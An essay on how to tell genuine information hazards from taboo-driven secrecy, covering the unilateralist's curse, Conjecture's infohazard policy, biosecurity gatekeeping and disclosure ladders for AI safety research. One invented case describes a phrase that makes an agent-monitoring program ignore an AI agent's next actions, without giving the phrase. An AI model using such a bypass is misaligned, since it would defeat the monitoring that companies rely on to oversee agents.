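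But people tell embarrassing secrets to their friends too, so it is more revealing to ask whether he would tell someone independent who might disagree with him. Refusing even this doesn't prove that he is avoiding a taboo. He may have signed a contract that forbids it, or the possible loss may be so large that he doesn't want to risk one more person leaking the information.

### What would change his answer

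People should worry about misuse equally whether they like a finding or dislike it. This test comes from a comment on *Information Hazards and Community Hazards*, a post about a LessWrong discussion group in Columbus. The group used the term "community hazard" for emotionally difficult topics that could tear it apart. If a member thought a topic might be a community hazard, the group would first discuss whether to discuss it. The commenter warned that people might apply the label only to the arguments on one side of a dispute, such as abortion. Another commenter avoided pointing out the weaknesses of utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being, for fear of changing attitudes that seemed valuable.

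Asking whether someone would also decline to discuss the opposite finding is a fair test only if both findings are equally dangerous, and opposite findings rarely are. For example, news that a lock is easy to pick helps burglars more than news that it is hard to pick. A better comparison is with a finding he welcomes that contains the same kind of detail. How he handled such a finding in the past is better evidence than what he says he would do.

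A refusal based on misuse should also end when the danger does. The order requires officials to set a date or event for releasing each secret, and forbids them to keep anything secret indefinitely. If they can't name an earlier date, the standard period is 10 years, which they can extend to 25. Some information can stay secret for longer, such as the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. The security researcher can say that she will explain the attack once users have installed the fix, whereas someone avoiding embarrassment may have a motive to stay silent for as long as the threatened careers last.

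Al-Zawahiri's letter suggests that information can remain dangerous after it is published. Under the order, a leak doesn't automatically declassify information. Officials can reclassify released information only if they can recover it without drawing undue attention to it. So a person may have a good reason to stay silent about something public, but he should be able to say who hasn't noticed it yet.

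A promise to reconsider by a set date is also worth little unless someone keeps it. According to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), a post by the office that oversees classification, more than 1,200 appeals against secrecy were waiting for a decision in August 2026. More than half were there because an agency had missed a deadline.

### How he treats people who ask

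Someone who fears misuse has a reason to point the asker to a safer route, such as a different question or a person to contact, since she may otherwise go looking on her own. Under the order, people with access to a secret are "encouraged and expected" to challenge its secrecy if they think it is improper, and they are protected from retribution and get an impartial review. *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack* suggests a hotline that newcomers could text to ask whether something is an infohazard and where they may discuss it.

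Communities that enforce a taboo punish people for asking about it, but they may also punish people for creating real danger. The order, for example, provides penalties for officials who fail to protect secrets. A colleague should therefore notice whether people get into trouble for asking or only for publishing the details. A polite reply can also mislead her, because a manager who always offers to discuss a subject later, and never does, is still enforcing a taboo.

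### How much the answers prove

None of these tests is decisive. Suppose a man declines to discuss an idea, and a colleague thinks he is equally likely to be guarding a real hazard or avoiding a taboo. She guesses that 80% of people guarding a real hazard would agree to describe the danger to an independent reviewer, as would 40% of people avoiding a taboo, perhaps because they can invent a plausible danger. The chance that he is guarding a hazard then rises from 50% to 67% if he agrees, and falls to 25% if he refuses.

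A second favourable answer of the same strength would raise the chance to 80% if the two answers were independent. They usually aren't, because a person who can invent a danger can also promise to speak when it ends. Actions that are hard to fake are better evidence. For example, the security researcher has already reported the weakness to the software's maker, who can confirm it.

### Millidge's four conditions

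Beren Millidge, who has worked at the AI safety company Conjecture, proposed a stricter standard for results that could make AI more capable. *The problem with infohazards as a concept*, a LessWrong discussion of his essay, quotes it. He would let people call such a result hazardous only if they have strong empirical evidence that it meets four conditions:

1. It advances AI capabilities substantially, by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.
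2. It works on real machine learning systems at scale.
3. Machine learning researchers don't already know about it.
4. It has no implications for safety and matters only for capabilities.

Millidge accepts that some ideas are hazardous. He thinks that someone who discovers how to train AI a hundred times faster should generally keep quiet about it. But he objects to how often people in AI safety claim that an idea is hazardous, and thinks these claims are common because they block the feedback that would expose bad ideas.

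He argues that people who claim to have a dangerous idea appear both clever and responsible. Nobody else can test the idea, so nobody can show that it is wrong, and claimants face no consequences for exaggerating. They may not check whether the idea is new, since a literature search is tedious and they don't plan to pursue the idea anyway. Because they have never seen one of their ideas fail, they conclude that dangerous ideas are easy to find.

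Suppose a researcher has 20 ideas that would be dangerous if they worked, but only one of them is both new and sound. If she keeps all 20 secret, her secrecy about the other 19 protects nobody, and she never learns which ones they are. This could still be the right policy if the one new and sound idea is dangerous enough. But she has no way to improve her judgement, and other researchers lose whatever they could have learned from the 19.

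Millidge supports this mainly with his own experience. He says people have often told him supposedly dangerous ideas that had already been published, with mixed evidence that they worked. When a commenter asked for examples, one reply gave a second-hand story about a useful prompting method that a company had kept quiet shortly before others published it. That method worked well, so the story supports his point about novelty more than his point about bad ideas.

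### Harms that nobody can demonstrate first

Another commenter objected to the requirement that a result already work at scale. In a world with modern aircraft but no rockets, early rockets would perform far worse than the aircraft, and wouldn't fly at all until someone invented rocket fuel. The fuel would be important progress, but no test on existing aircraft would reveal it. The commenter thinks advanced AI may likewise need new ideas, and that theoretical neuroscientists may be finding parts of them in models that don't yet do anything impressive.

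This objection is sound. Showing that a method works at scale can mean building the dangerous thing, as with a biological weapon. But if a hazard claim needs no evidence, any untested idea can be called hazardous, and Millidge's problem returns.

The classification order doesn't require an official to demonstrate damage, but he must be able to describe damage that disclosure "reasonably could be expected" to cause. Someone who hasn't demonstrated a harm could meet a similar standard by describing it specifically and saying what would change his mind. The weaker his evidence is, the shorter the silence should be and the fewer people it should bind. An untested worry might justify six months of private silence while a reviewer looks into it, but it doesn't justify forbidding a whole field to discuss the subject.

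When harms are common enough to count, people can ask for evidence of them. Clark and colleagues, in their paper on censorship by scientists, recommend measuring claimed harms openly instead of relying on the intuitions of a small editorial board. That would work for fears about public opinion, but not for a catastrophe that has never happened.

Millidge's requirement that the idea be unknown is the easiest to defend, because a literature search takes little effort and doesn't reveal the idea to anyone. But the commenter pointed out that somebody has probably proposed most important ideas already, and that few people listened. A stranger who repeats such an idea changes little, whereas a leading researcher who presents it in a keynote, or publishes code that anyone can run, may persuade thousands of people to try it. "Known" should therefore mean known to the people who might misuse the idea,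 and taken seriously by them.

The requirement that a hazardous result have no implications for safety is too strict if taken literally. Most important discoveries about AI have some bearing on safety, so a tiny benefit could keep a very dangerous result from counting as hazardous. The commenter would ask whether other researchers will eventually publish the idea. If they will, it might make sense to wait and work on something else, which also loses little if the idea turns out to be wrong. But publishing an idea that others will publish anyway also does less harm, so the decision depends on how much safety researchers would gain by having it early.

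### Secret reasons and power

Millidge also warns that people can use hazard claims to exert power over others. A manager who forbids staff to share "hazardous" information can stop them from comparing notes about his behaviour. He can demand obedience by claiming to have a good reason that he can't reveal, and threaten a whistleblower with dismissal. Senior people usually know more secrets, and they often decide what counts as one. Millidge gives no cases, but this kind of abuse is possible wherever nobody can question the rule.

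Secret reasons can cause trouble even if everyone is honest. *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack* describes the case for stockpiling high-quality respirators for a pandemic. At $500 each, enough for 1% of the world's population would cost $40 billion, and they last only about five years. Advocates need a strong argument to justify that expense, but part of the argument depends on details about dangerous pathogens that they don't want to publish. According to the post, officials and scientists outside the group have become suspicious of advice given without its reasons.

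*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes a useful limit on withholding evidence. Authors would list each safety claim and how much of its evidence they want to restrict, and a confidential panel would check whether material reserved for selected readers is sensitive. Authors could mention a claim in the most restricted category as background, but they couldn't use it to argue that a model's safeguards are adequate.

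The same limit applies in conversation, where a person may keep a secret but shouldn't use it to win an argument. The security researcher asks the journalist to accept that she won't explain the attack. If she also asked him to support a new law for reasons she couldn't give, he would be right to want someone independent to check those reasons.

### When a question is both hazardous and taboo

Many findings are both dangerous and embarrassing. A company whose safeguard has failed might want to hide both the method that defeated it, which attackers could use, and the failure itself, which customers should know about. The tests work better if the listener applies them to each part of a finding separately.

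*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an arrangement that does this, in which outside evaluators review an AI developer and write a public report. The developer has a limited time to correct errors and request redactions of sensitive information, but the evaluators control the text, so they can remove the method and still report the failure. The paper also discusses letting the developer block publication of the findings if it discloses the purpose and dates of the review. That would protect an embarrassed company as well as a vulnerable one, though readers would at least know that a review took place.

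Hazardous questions can't always be separated from uncomfortable ones. In disputes about research on group differences, the feared harm comes from people believing the unpopular conclusion, so removing technical details wouldn't make the discussion safe. In such cases, evidence about how people react is more useful for telling the two apart than the wording of the refusal.

### When naming the danger creates it

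Requiring someone to name a path to harm is unfair if they are worried about an attention hazard, because naming the path would draw attention to it. Similarly, under the classification order, officials must normally state a reason for secrecy but may leave it out if it would reveal more secret information. *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack* notes that experienced people may be unable to tell a newcomer whether an idea is hazardous without adding to the risk.

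A researcher who refuses to answer can still describe the danger in general terms. He might say that it involves a weakness few attackers have noticed, that outsiders would be the victims, and that he has told a named reviewer. If even that reveals too much, he can adopt a general rule, such as never discussing attack methods with strangers. Every refusal would be a clue if he refused only when he had something to hide, but strangers learn nothing from a refusal under the rule. He also has to withhold harmless answers, so the rule should cover a narrow class of questions.

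### People who believe their own excuses

The tests are weakest against a sincere person who has mistaken discomfort for danger, because he will describe a path to harm and believe it. Even in fields with real hazards, people have other reasons to keep quiet, and few of them separate those reasons from the hazards when they consider their own silence. The head of a grant programme did so in a comment on the biosecurity post, writing that the programme could become much more transparent by overcoming obstacles unrelated to infohazards, such as the time it takes to share information, relationships with possible donors, and public relations.

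One remedy is to decide what to withhold before anyone knows the result. Before testing a safeguard, for example, a team could agree in writing to keep any working method of attack private for 90 days and to publish the success rate whatever it is. If the rate is humiliating, a member who now calls it hazardous has to explain why he didn't think so before. He may have a good explanation, since tests do produce surprises.

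### Three invented questions

Three imaginary cases in AI safety show how the tests work together.

In the first case, several companies use the same program to monitor their AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. A researcher has found a phrase that makes the program ignore whatever an agent does next. A student asks her for the phrase.

In the second case, a junior analyst asks the director of a research institute how accurate its best-known forecasters have been. Their predictions about AI are all public, and she wants to score them. The director says this would be an infohazard.

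In the third, a laboratory tests AI models for the ability to help with cyberattacks and has declared several of them safe. An employee finds that the test misses a whole class of attacks. She asks her manager why the laboratory hasn't told anyone, and he says the subject is too dangerous to discuss.

| Test | The phrase | The forecasters | The faulty test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path to harm | Criminals could use agents unnoticed | The public would lose confidence | Attackers would learn which abilities the test misses |
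| Who would suffer | The companies' customers | The forecasters and the institute | Victims of attacks, and the laboratory's reputation |
| If the idea were false | She would discuss it | He would discuss it only after someone had disproved it | He would discuss the missed attacks, but not the laboratory's conduct |
| What is withheld | Only the phrase | The whole subject | The whole subject, though only some details are dangerous |
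| Vetted listeners | She has told the program's maker | He would tell only the forecasters' friends | He has told one model's developer, but no independent reviewer |
| A welcome finding | She also withheld details of a defence that would have revealed the phrase | He published an earlier, flattering score | He published favourable results, without technical details |
| When silence ends | After the repair, or in 90 days | Never | When a new test is ready, but with no date for admitting the failure |
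| Treatment of the asker | She suggests studying how often such programs fail | He warns the analyst about her career | He thanks her for the details, but rebukes her for asking who knew |

The researcher with the phrase is almost certainly holding back because of the danger. The student can still study the general problem and ask the program's maker whether the weakness exists.

The director is probably avoiding a taboo subject. He may be right that a poor score would make officials less willing to listen to warnings about AI, and he could argue openly for presenting the results carefully. But the predictions are public, and officials who rely on the forecasters have good reason to want to know how often the forecasters are right. The analyst could offer to publish the score whatever it is, and see whether the director still objects.

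The manager has a good reason to hide which attacks the test misses, but a bad one for hiding that it misses some. The laboratory should withdraw its assurances about the models now, and give the details only to the developers and an independent reviewer until it has a better test. Attackers may infer from the withdrawal that there is a gap to look for. But if the laboratory says nothing, developers will keep releasing models because of a test that the laboratory's staff know is flawed.

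## Why one person should not decide alone

In each of the three invented cases, one person decided what everyone else would hear. Even careful people misjudge the effects of speaking, and when several of them know the same thing, it becomes public if just one is too optimistic about sharing it. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse. A harmful act tends to happen when any one of several well-meaning people can do it alone and each judges with some error.

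The idea comes from auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as one example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that this secrecy kept nuclear policy in the hands of a small elite, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether that was a mistake. They are surer that Thomas Austin made one when he imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, which many other people could have done but hadn't.

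### The arithmetic of acting alone

Suppose that disclosing a finding has a true value of −1, so nobody should disclose it. Each person who knows the finding estimates this value with a random error, drawn from a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Anyone whose estimate is positive discloses the finding.

To publish wrongly, a person has to overestimate the value by more than 1, which happens 16% of the time. If five people know the finding, all of them stay silent only 0.84⁵ = 42% of the time, so at least one publishes 58% of the time. With ten people, the figure is 82%. In general, the chance that somebody publishes is

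1 − F(−V)ᴺ

where V is the true value, N is the number of people, and F(x) is the chance that one person's error is no greater than x.

Nobody in this model is selfish or biased towards publishing. The average of the five estimates would usually be close to the truth, but the person with the highest estimate determines whether the idea is published.

The risk depends on how large the harm is compared with people's errors in estimating it. If disclosure is worth −3, at least one of five people will publish less than 1% of the time, because hardly anyone makes a mistake that large. If it is worth −0.1, somebody will publish about 95% of the time but do little damage. The unilateralist's curse therefore does the most damage in between, where the harm is real and sensible people can still disagree about it.

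The same arithmetic leads a committee to suppress too much when any member can veto disclosure. Suppose disclosure is worth +1, and each of five reviewers has a 16% chance of wrongly judging its value to be negative. If any one of them can veto it, they will suppress the useful finding 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse, and compare it to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. The table shows how often different arrangements fail, assuming errors are independent.

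| Who decides | Publishes a finding worth −1 | Suppresses a finding worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 16% | 16% |
| Any of five can publish | 58% | 0.01% |
| Any of five can veto | 0.01% | 58% |
| Majority vote of five | 3% | 3% |
| Average of five estimates | 1% | 1% |

People are more likely to notice when somebody publishes a dangerous finding than when a committee suppresses a finding that should have been published, because outsiders rarely learn what a committee has blocked. A committee that wrongly suppresses half of what it reads may therefore believe it has an excellent record.

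### Talking, voting and raising the bar

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who share the power to act become less willing to use it alone. The most obvious way to follow it is to compare evidence and reasons before anyone acts. That can be difficult with an information hazard, because a person may not know who else has the information, and consulting others may require making the disclosure in dispute. People can also disagree after hearing the same facts.

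Someone who can't talk to the others can set a higher bar for publishing. She asks what she would conclude if her estimate of the finding's value were the highest, so that everyone else who knows had decided against publishing. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high the bar should be if harmful and useful disclosures are equally common and most have small effects. Two people should each publish only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and four people only if it exceeds 1. If the finding is worth −1, the chance that at least one of four people publishes it is about 9% under this rule, compared with 50% if they follow their first impressions. If it is worth +1, the chance is still 94% under the rule. But each person has to guess how many others know, and her restraint does little good if the others don't do the same.

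*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, imagines 15 researchers who each have an impression of whether publishing a paper would do good. Each impression is right 75% of the time. If they all follow their impressions, at least one of them will publish a harmful paper 99% of the time. A more thoughtful researcher notices that her choice matters only if the other 14 stay silent, and concludes that she must have missed something. But if all 15 reason this way, she can learn nothing about the paper from the others' silence, so she might as well trust her own impression again.

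The researchers can escape the circle if each one with a favourable impression publishes at random, about 15% of the time. By the post's formula, a harmful paper then appears 43% of the time, and a good one stays unpublished 18% of the time. Careful reasoning in private is much better than none, but asking the others is better still, because a majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

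The remaining remedy is to let the group decide what to do while each member keeps their own opinion, which Bostrom and colleagues call "comply in action, defy in thought". The group might follow an existing law or hold a vote. Letting an arbitrarily chosen member decide, such as the tallest, would also remove the unilateralist's curse, but it would leave everyone exposed to that person's errors. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for continuing. Where no vote is possible, a person can imagine one and publish only if she thinks most of the others would approve.

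Choosing the voters is hard. If only those able to publish can vote, the vote leaves out people who would bear the harm. It also leaves out anyone who thought the work too dangerous to learn, which favours enthusiasts. But a person who intends to publish however the vote goes has a weak claim to a vote. Bostrom and colleagues raise these problems without settling them.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

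Pooling judgements helps because people's independent errors tend to cancel out, but it doesn't remove the errors they share. Suppose half the variance in each person's error comes from a shared source, such as the same training or the same alarming article. Averaging five estimates then leaves a 10% chance of publishing the finding worth −1, compared with 1% if the errors were fully independent. Averaging a hundred estimates reduces it only to 8%.

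A bias that affects everyone equally is worse. Suppose a shared fear makes every estimate too low by 2, so that a disclosure worth +1 looks like −1. A majority vote among five people would then suppress it 97% of the time. If any of the five could publish alone, it would come out 58% of the time. Similarly, if the man at the institute asked whether its programme is too dangerous to discuss, he would learn more from one outsider than from four colleagues who sincerely agreed that it is but whose salaries depend on it.

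The best argument for defying the group is that much of what we now call progress began with individuals whose contemporaries disapproved, as Bostrom and colleagues concede. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember such rebels' successes better than their failures, and that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the public. They also accept that the unilateralist's curse may have done good in the past by offsetting excessive deference to authority.

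*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, argues that this deference persists. People still conform by reflex and stay loyal to their friends, and institutions still punish dissenters with lawsuits or lost promotions. According to the post, a general principle of conformity would slow progress, and arguments about specific harms would be preferable. The post makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, but describes well-meaning individuals as a minor part of the danger there. Commenters replied that the past may be a poor guide because new technologies increasingly have irreversible effects. One suggested that people form their views separately and then act together, since agreement means more when it comes from people who usually disagree.

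Whether the curse or the shared bias is the bigger problem depends on the institutions involved. Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) points out that society already manages many such errors. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should normally pass it on, because later testing is designed to catch the dangers. Armstrong thinks that the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and that future AI belongs in all three groups.

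Armstrong also describes scientists who altered flu viruses in ways critics feared could lead to a disaster. When challenged, they relied on internal reviews, reviews by researchers with similar priorities, and general arguments for the pursuit of knowledge. These methods had developed for ordinary research problems. More reviewers of that kind would have added little, because they would have had the same reasons to approve.

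### One company's rules

Few AI safety organisations have published rules for deciding who may hear what. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) covers discoveries that might make AI more capable, such as a technique for training networks faster. It also covers the fact that the company uses or is interested in a published technique of this kind, since revealing this could draw attention to the technique. The policy usefully and explicitly excludes threats to the company's reputation. But a faster way to train networks is also worth money, so this exclusion doesn't fully separate public danger from commercial advantage.

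Every project is secret, private, or public. Named individuals may know about a secret project, looser groups about a private one, and anyone about a public one. Each secret or private project has an access document listing who knows about it and what they may tell others. A coordinator, who is also the chief executive, has access to every project. Other employees should ideally not even know how many secret projects exist.

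In a forum post about the policy, Conjecture explains this caution with a calculation. If each of 30 employees has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that they all do is 74%. At 95% each, it falls to 21%, and at 90% to 4%. The calculation assumes that the employees' errors are independent, which may not be true, but it shows why a widely shared secret is hard to keep even with a trustworthy staff.

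The policy makes it much easier to restrict information than to release it. Anyone can ask to start a project in secret, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal. The coordinator and every member have to agree before a secret project can become private. Every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders have to agree before a private project can become public. If a project has five members who judge independently, and publication is worth +1, at least one of them will object 58% of the time. In practice they would talk first, which should lower the figure. The company knows that its rules favour secrecy, and defends this by arguing that a leak could be catastrophic. That is a reasonable argument for protecting the most dangerous discoveries, but the policy makes secrecy the default for any new project that could conceivably advance AI capabilities.

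The outsiders Conjecture was considering, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, were all known for their work on AI alignment. They could catch a careless mistake, but might share the company's assumptions about what is dangerous. A machine learning researcher with no stake in alignment could say whether a technique was as new or as powerful as its inventors believed.

Other parts of the policy make errors easier to find. The whole staff reviews it every quarter, and employees who are asked directly should say that they are following a policy that hides things, and explain why. However, the accompanying advice is usually to avoid any hint that a hazard exists. If someone leaks a secret, the coordinator decides whether the leak was deliberate, or the next person in line does if the coordinator is the suspect. A deliberate leak would mean dismissal. Because secrecy can isolate people,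 the company also offers staff two confidants outside the senior management.

### Requests to delete a post

Forum moderators have to judge what other people say. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, a LessWrong user asked the site to remove a post criticising the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency. An administrator refused and explained why in *Thoughts on the Scope of LessWrong’s Infohazard Policies*.

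According to the administrator, people who work on the worst biological risks agree on suppressing two kinds of information: designs for pathogens that could kill millions, and weaknesses that currently leave systems open to attack. If someone posted a pathogen design, the administrator would move it back to the author's private drafts, discuss it with the author and introduce them to people who have dealt with the problem before. If the author seemed indifferent to the damage it could do, the post would stay off the site. The author could still publish elsewhere, but LessWrong ranks highly in search results, so removal would make the design harder to find.

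The administrator then imagined how criticism of the CDC might kill people. The post might spread, the public might lose faith in the agency, and some people might later ignore its advice to quarantine. That harm would be serious but would not threaten humanity's survival, and the post also had benefits. Readers needed to know when they could rely on official advice, and agencies are most likely to reform during a crisis. The administrator also objected in principle to protecting powerful institutions from honest criticism.

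One critic replied that the complaint had been about the post's quality. He thought the post contained factual errors and told people who knew nothing about the disease to disregard the CDC in future. That is a different reason for removing a post, and moderators who act on it should say so.

The administrator originally used advice on escaping quarantine as an example of a post LessWrong would remove. In a later note, the administrator was less confident about this example, because people often give such advice out of distrust of the government, so removing it could also suppress political criticism.

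The administrator said the unilateralist's curse didn't describe this case, because it wasn't one where 95% of people thought publication bad and 5% thought it good. The administrator was right to compare how many people held each view, but didn't explain how anyone had measured opinion. The curse applies equally to deletion. If any one of five moderators can remove a post, authors face the same five vetoes as in the table. Moderators could reduce both errors by letting one person hide a post for a day or two while the rest vote on whether to restore it.

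### Rules for a whole field

Even if every organisation decides by majority vote, the curse can reappear between organisations. Suppose ten organisations know of the finding, which is worth −1, and each lets five staff members vote. Each organisation has only a 3% chance of wrongly publishing, but the chance that at least one does is 27%. This is far better than letting all 50 people act alone, which would make publication almost certain, but the least careful organisation can still decide whether the finding is published.

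In *Needed*, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy (2020) called for a common approach to dangerous results. She said that AI safety organisations might have policies on such results but, as far as she knew, did not share or coordinate them publicly. (The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for one, already kept much of its work private.) She wanted alignment researchers to debate publicly whom to ask for advice, which results to publish, and what to do with the rest, including whether to run experiments in secret. She expected researchers to publish most results while safe AI remained a broad collective effort, and to have stronger reasons for secrecy once a single group might be able to complete it.

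A commenter objected that safety researchers would be unwise to agree on what to withhold from the public without consulting the wider AI research community, whose work was a large part of the subject. He warned that rules imposed from outside make people defensive. Kosoy answered that she meant guidelines for her own research and for others who wanted them. She believed that most of what the wider community did was actively harmful, and she wanted to withhold information from that community more than from the general public.

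Kosoy is right that researchers don't need a stranger's permission to keep quiet about their own work, and it would make little sense to give a vote to the people they fear will misuse it. But her view that these people do harm is an assumption that alignment researchers may share and get wrong. She could have outsiders test it without showing them any results, for example by asking them how quickly the field adopts new methods or how often its researchers rediscover each other's ideas. The commenter's case is stronger when a rule binds people who had no say in it, or when the people who wrote it ask governments to trust conclusions they won't explain.

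Kosoy also noted that useful guidelines would need a list of the discoveries still needed to build advanced AI, and that the list might itself be dangerous. Keeping the guidelines secret would protect the list, but then few people could criticise or follow them.

Commenters also disagreed about how firm the rules should be. One preferred to call them "guidance", since authors who disliked a policy could publish elsewhere, and suggested listing trusted people who would give confidential advice. Kosoy agreed that nobody could enforce a policy, but thought that people who pledged to follow one might earn enough trust to see unpublished work. That would encourage restraint, but it could also make agreeing to the rules a condition of joining the discussion.

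### Gatekeepers in biosecurity

Biosecurity shows what can happen when a few cautious people control that conversation. The 2023 forum post *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, cited earlier by its subtitle, *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack*, reports that the large grant-maker Open Philanthropy in effect controlled all efforts to bring people from effective altruism into biosecurity. According to the post, Open Philanthropy's staff were especially cautious and had too little time for newcomers to learn their reasoning through conversation. Open Philanthropy also funded the post's author.

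Newcomers therefore copied other people's conclusions. A researcher quoted in the post described a "gospel" of a few approved projects, and was tired of hearing people ask whether they should work on protective equipment or germ-killing ultraviolet light. The researcher knew of many other promising defences, but thought even some experienced colleagues were reluctant to explore them. In the comments, the organiser of a local group said its members, including biologists and engineers, dismissed biological risks as unimportant because neither they nor the organiser could see the scenarios that worried specialists. The secrecy may have been keeping out people the field needed.

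Interviews with other specialists support parts of this account. *Anonymous answers*, published by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, presents the views of 11 biosecurity experts, some of them from outside effective altruism. One said that a small number of people had used concerns about information hazards to gain a great deal of power. This expert liked most of them, but had seen them make too many errors on subjects where outsiders could check their reasoning, and so did not trust them on subjects where nobody could. Another complained that the field relied on small groups of people with very similar backgrounds. A third worried more about openness, because merely acknowledging that a harm is possible might inspire someone, and wanted public disclosure only when absolutely necessary. 80,000 Hours chose whom to interview, so the answers show the range of opinion, not how common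 each view is.

The 2023 post proposed a manual, a hotline and a closed online forum. Chris Bakerlee of Open Philanthropy and Tessa Alexanian had already written a manual for reading groups. Alexanian commented that some people she respected would disagree with it. Some wanted explicit rules instead of advice about how to raise concerns. Some thought that so many warnings might draw attention to the danger, and others that the manual encouraged too much secrecy. The post's author added that the manual did not cover blogs, shared documents or conversations with AI models. Even an incomplete manual has an advantage over private advice, because people can criticise a written rule without learning the secrets it protects.

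Calling the hotline would be quicker than reading a manual and would cover unforeseen cases. But if the same person answered every call, their errors would affect the whole field. Several people could take turns answering, compare a sample of their answers, and refer hard cases to a panel. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes a more formal arrangement for a research centre at RAND, an American policy institute, in which researchers and managers assess each project and an independent body oversees them.

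Someone without access to a panel can assemble a small one. The security researcher might ask an engineer at another firm, a specialist in how criminals operate, and someone who represents the software's users. She would describe the type of weakness without the details of the attack, and ask each for a written estimate before they heard the others'. They would also need to agree beforehand that a majority could decide either way, so that neither the boldest nor the most frightened member could settle the matter alone.

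## Choosing how much to withhold

A panel that can only publish a finding or withhold it will often choose badly, because many findings are only partly dangerous. Navaie's proposed code for AI safety research therefore includes a disclosure ladder, a graded set of options between full publication and silence. The table applies its four levels to the researcher who found a phrase that makes a monitoring program ignore AI agents.

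| Level | What the researchers release | In the case of the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Code, results, methods of evaluation, and data where the law allows | Everything, including the phrase |
| Public with redactions | The same, minus details that would help an attacker, with a recorded reason | How she tested the program and how often it failed, but not the phrase |
| Controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders who agree to terms | The phrase, to the program's maker and an independent tester |
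| Delayed release | The existence of a restriction and the reason for it now, the material later | A notice that she has found a weakness, and the phrase in 90 days |

She can combine these levels, for example by publishing the failure rate today, giving the phrase to the maker, and promising to publish the phrase once customers have installed a repair. The aim is to let people check the evidence for a claim without giving them the dangerous capability. Navaie compares this to drug companies, which keep their manufacturing methods secret but publish trial protocols and data on side effects.

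Redaction works only if readers can't reconstruct what is missing. The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and campaign groups, describes a hypothetical organisation that publishes only the parts of a project it considers safe, and a student who works out the rest from them. Redaction also does little to reduce an idea hazard, where the general idea is the dangerous part. A delay can become permanent if the researchers promise to publish "once the risk has fallen" and nobody ever decides that it has.

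Someone who can't decide between two levels has a reason to start with the more restrictive one, unless delay would do harm. She can release more later, as Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*. But a researcher who withholds a discovery may lose the credit for it, which gives her a selfish reason to publish. Wasil and colleagues suggest that laboratories store sensitive findings in private repositories that record the date of each deposit. If someone else later announces the same result, the researcher can prove she had it first.

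### A committee that has to sign its name

Navaie would have a committee choose the level on the ladder in each case. It would have at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer who had no part in the study, and an outside expert in the subject. He would let a company replace the outside expert with its own safety team if the knowledge is proprietary, but a named outsider must still take part if the researchers claim their work reduces the risk of a catastrophe. For claims that someone will use to justify releasing an AI system, he wants a standing body that keeps minutes, like the boards that review experiments on people.

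The committee fills in and signs the five-part template described earlier, which covers the threat model, the expected harm, possible mitigations, the disclosure level and a date or condition for reviewing the decision. It then adds an entry to a public log that gives the disclosure level, the date, the kind of material withheld and the signers' names, but not the material itself.

Anyone may appeal on the grounds that the restriction is too broad, that the committee was not independent enough, or that the review date has passed. A new committee decides the appeal, and at least half its members must have taken no part in the first decision. Navaie wants the members named so that their reputations are at stake and challengers know whom to argue with.

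The man at the institute would find this uncomfortable. He would have to record in his log that he was withholding all discussion of whether a research programme works, and write about donors under "threat model". Two people from outside would then have to sign the entry.

One weakness is that Navaie uses the same ladder for trade secrets as for information hazards. If a log entry records only that a company has restricted its training methods, readers can't tell whether the company is worried about terrorists or competitors. His rules against abuse require the log to give a reason, and that requirement needs to be strict. The Partnership on AI warns that a company could use responsible publication as a cover for protecting its intellectual property.

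Navaie calls the code a proposal, not a validated intervention. He tested its scoring system on eight influential papers, and a second person who scored three of them mostly agreed with the first scorer. This shows that people can apply the scores fairly consistently, but it doesn't show whether committees would restrict the right things.

### What this costs a small group

Suppose a team of four has ten doubtful results a year, and each needs three reviewers, two of them independent, for four hours apiece. The reviews take 120 hours a year. In a team that small, both independent reviewers will probably have to come from outside, so the team needs 80 hours of skilled and possibly unpaid help. A large company can spare the time. A small group may avoid asking whether its results are hazardous, or may withhold them informally, without a committee.

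Navaie accepts that a laboratory adopting the code alone would take on burdens that its competitors avoid. He suggests that conferences, funders and regulators should require everyone to follow it. That would make the competition fairer, but small groups would have no more time to comply. The Partnership on AI warned that heavy review can put small organisations at a disadvantage and tempt researchers to avoid it altogether.

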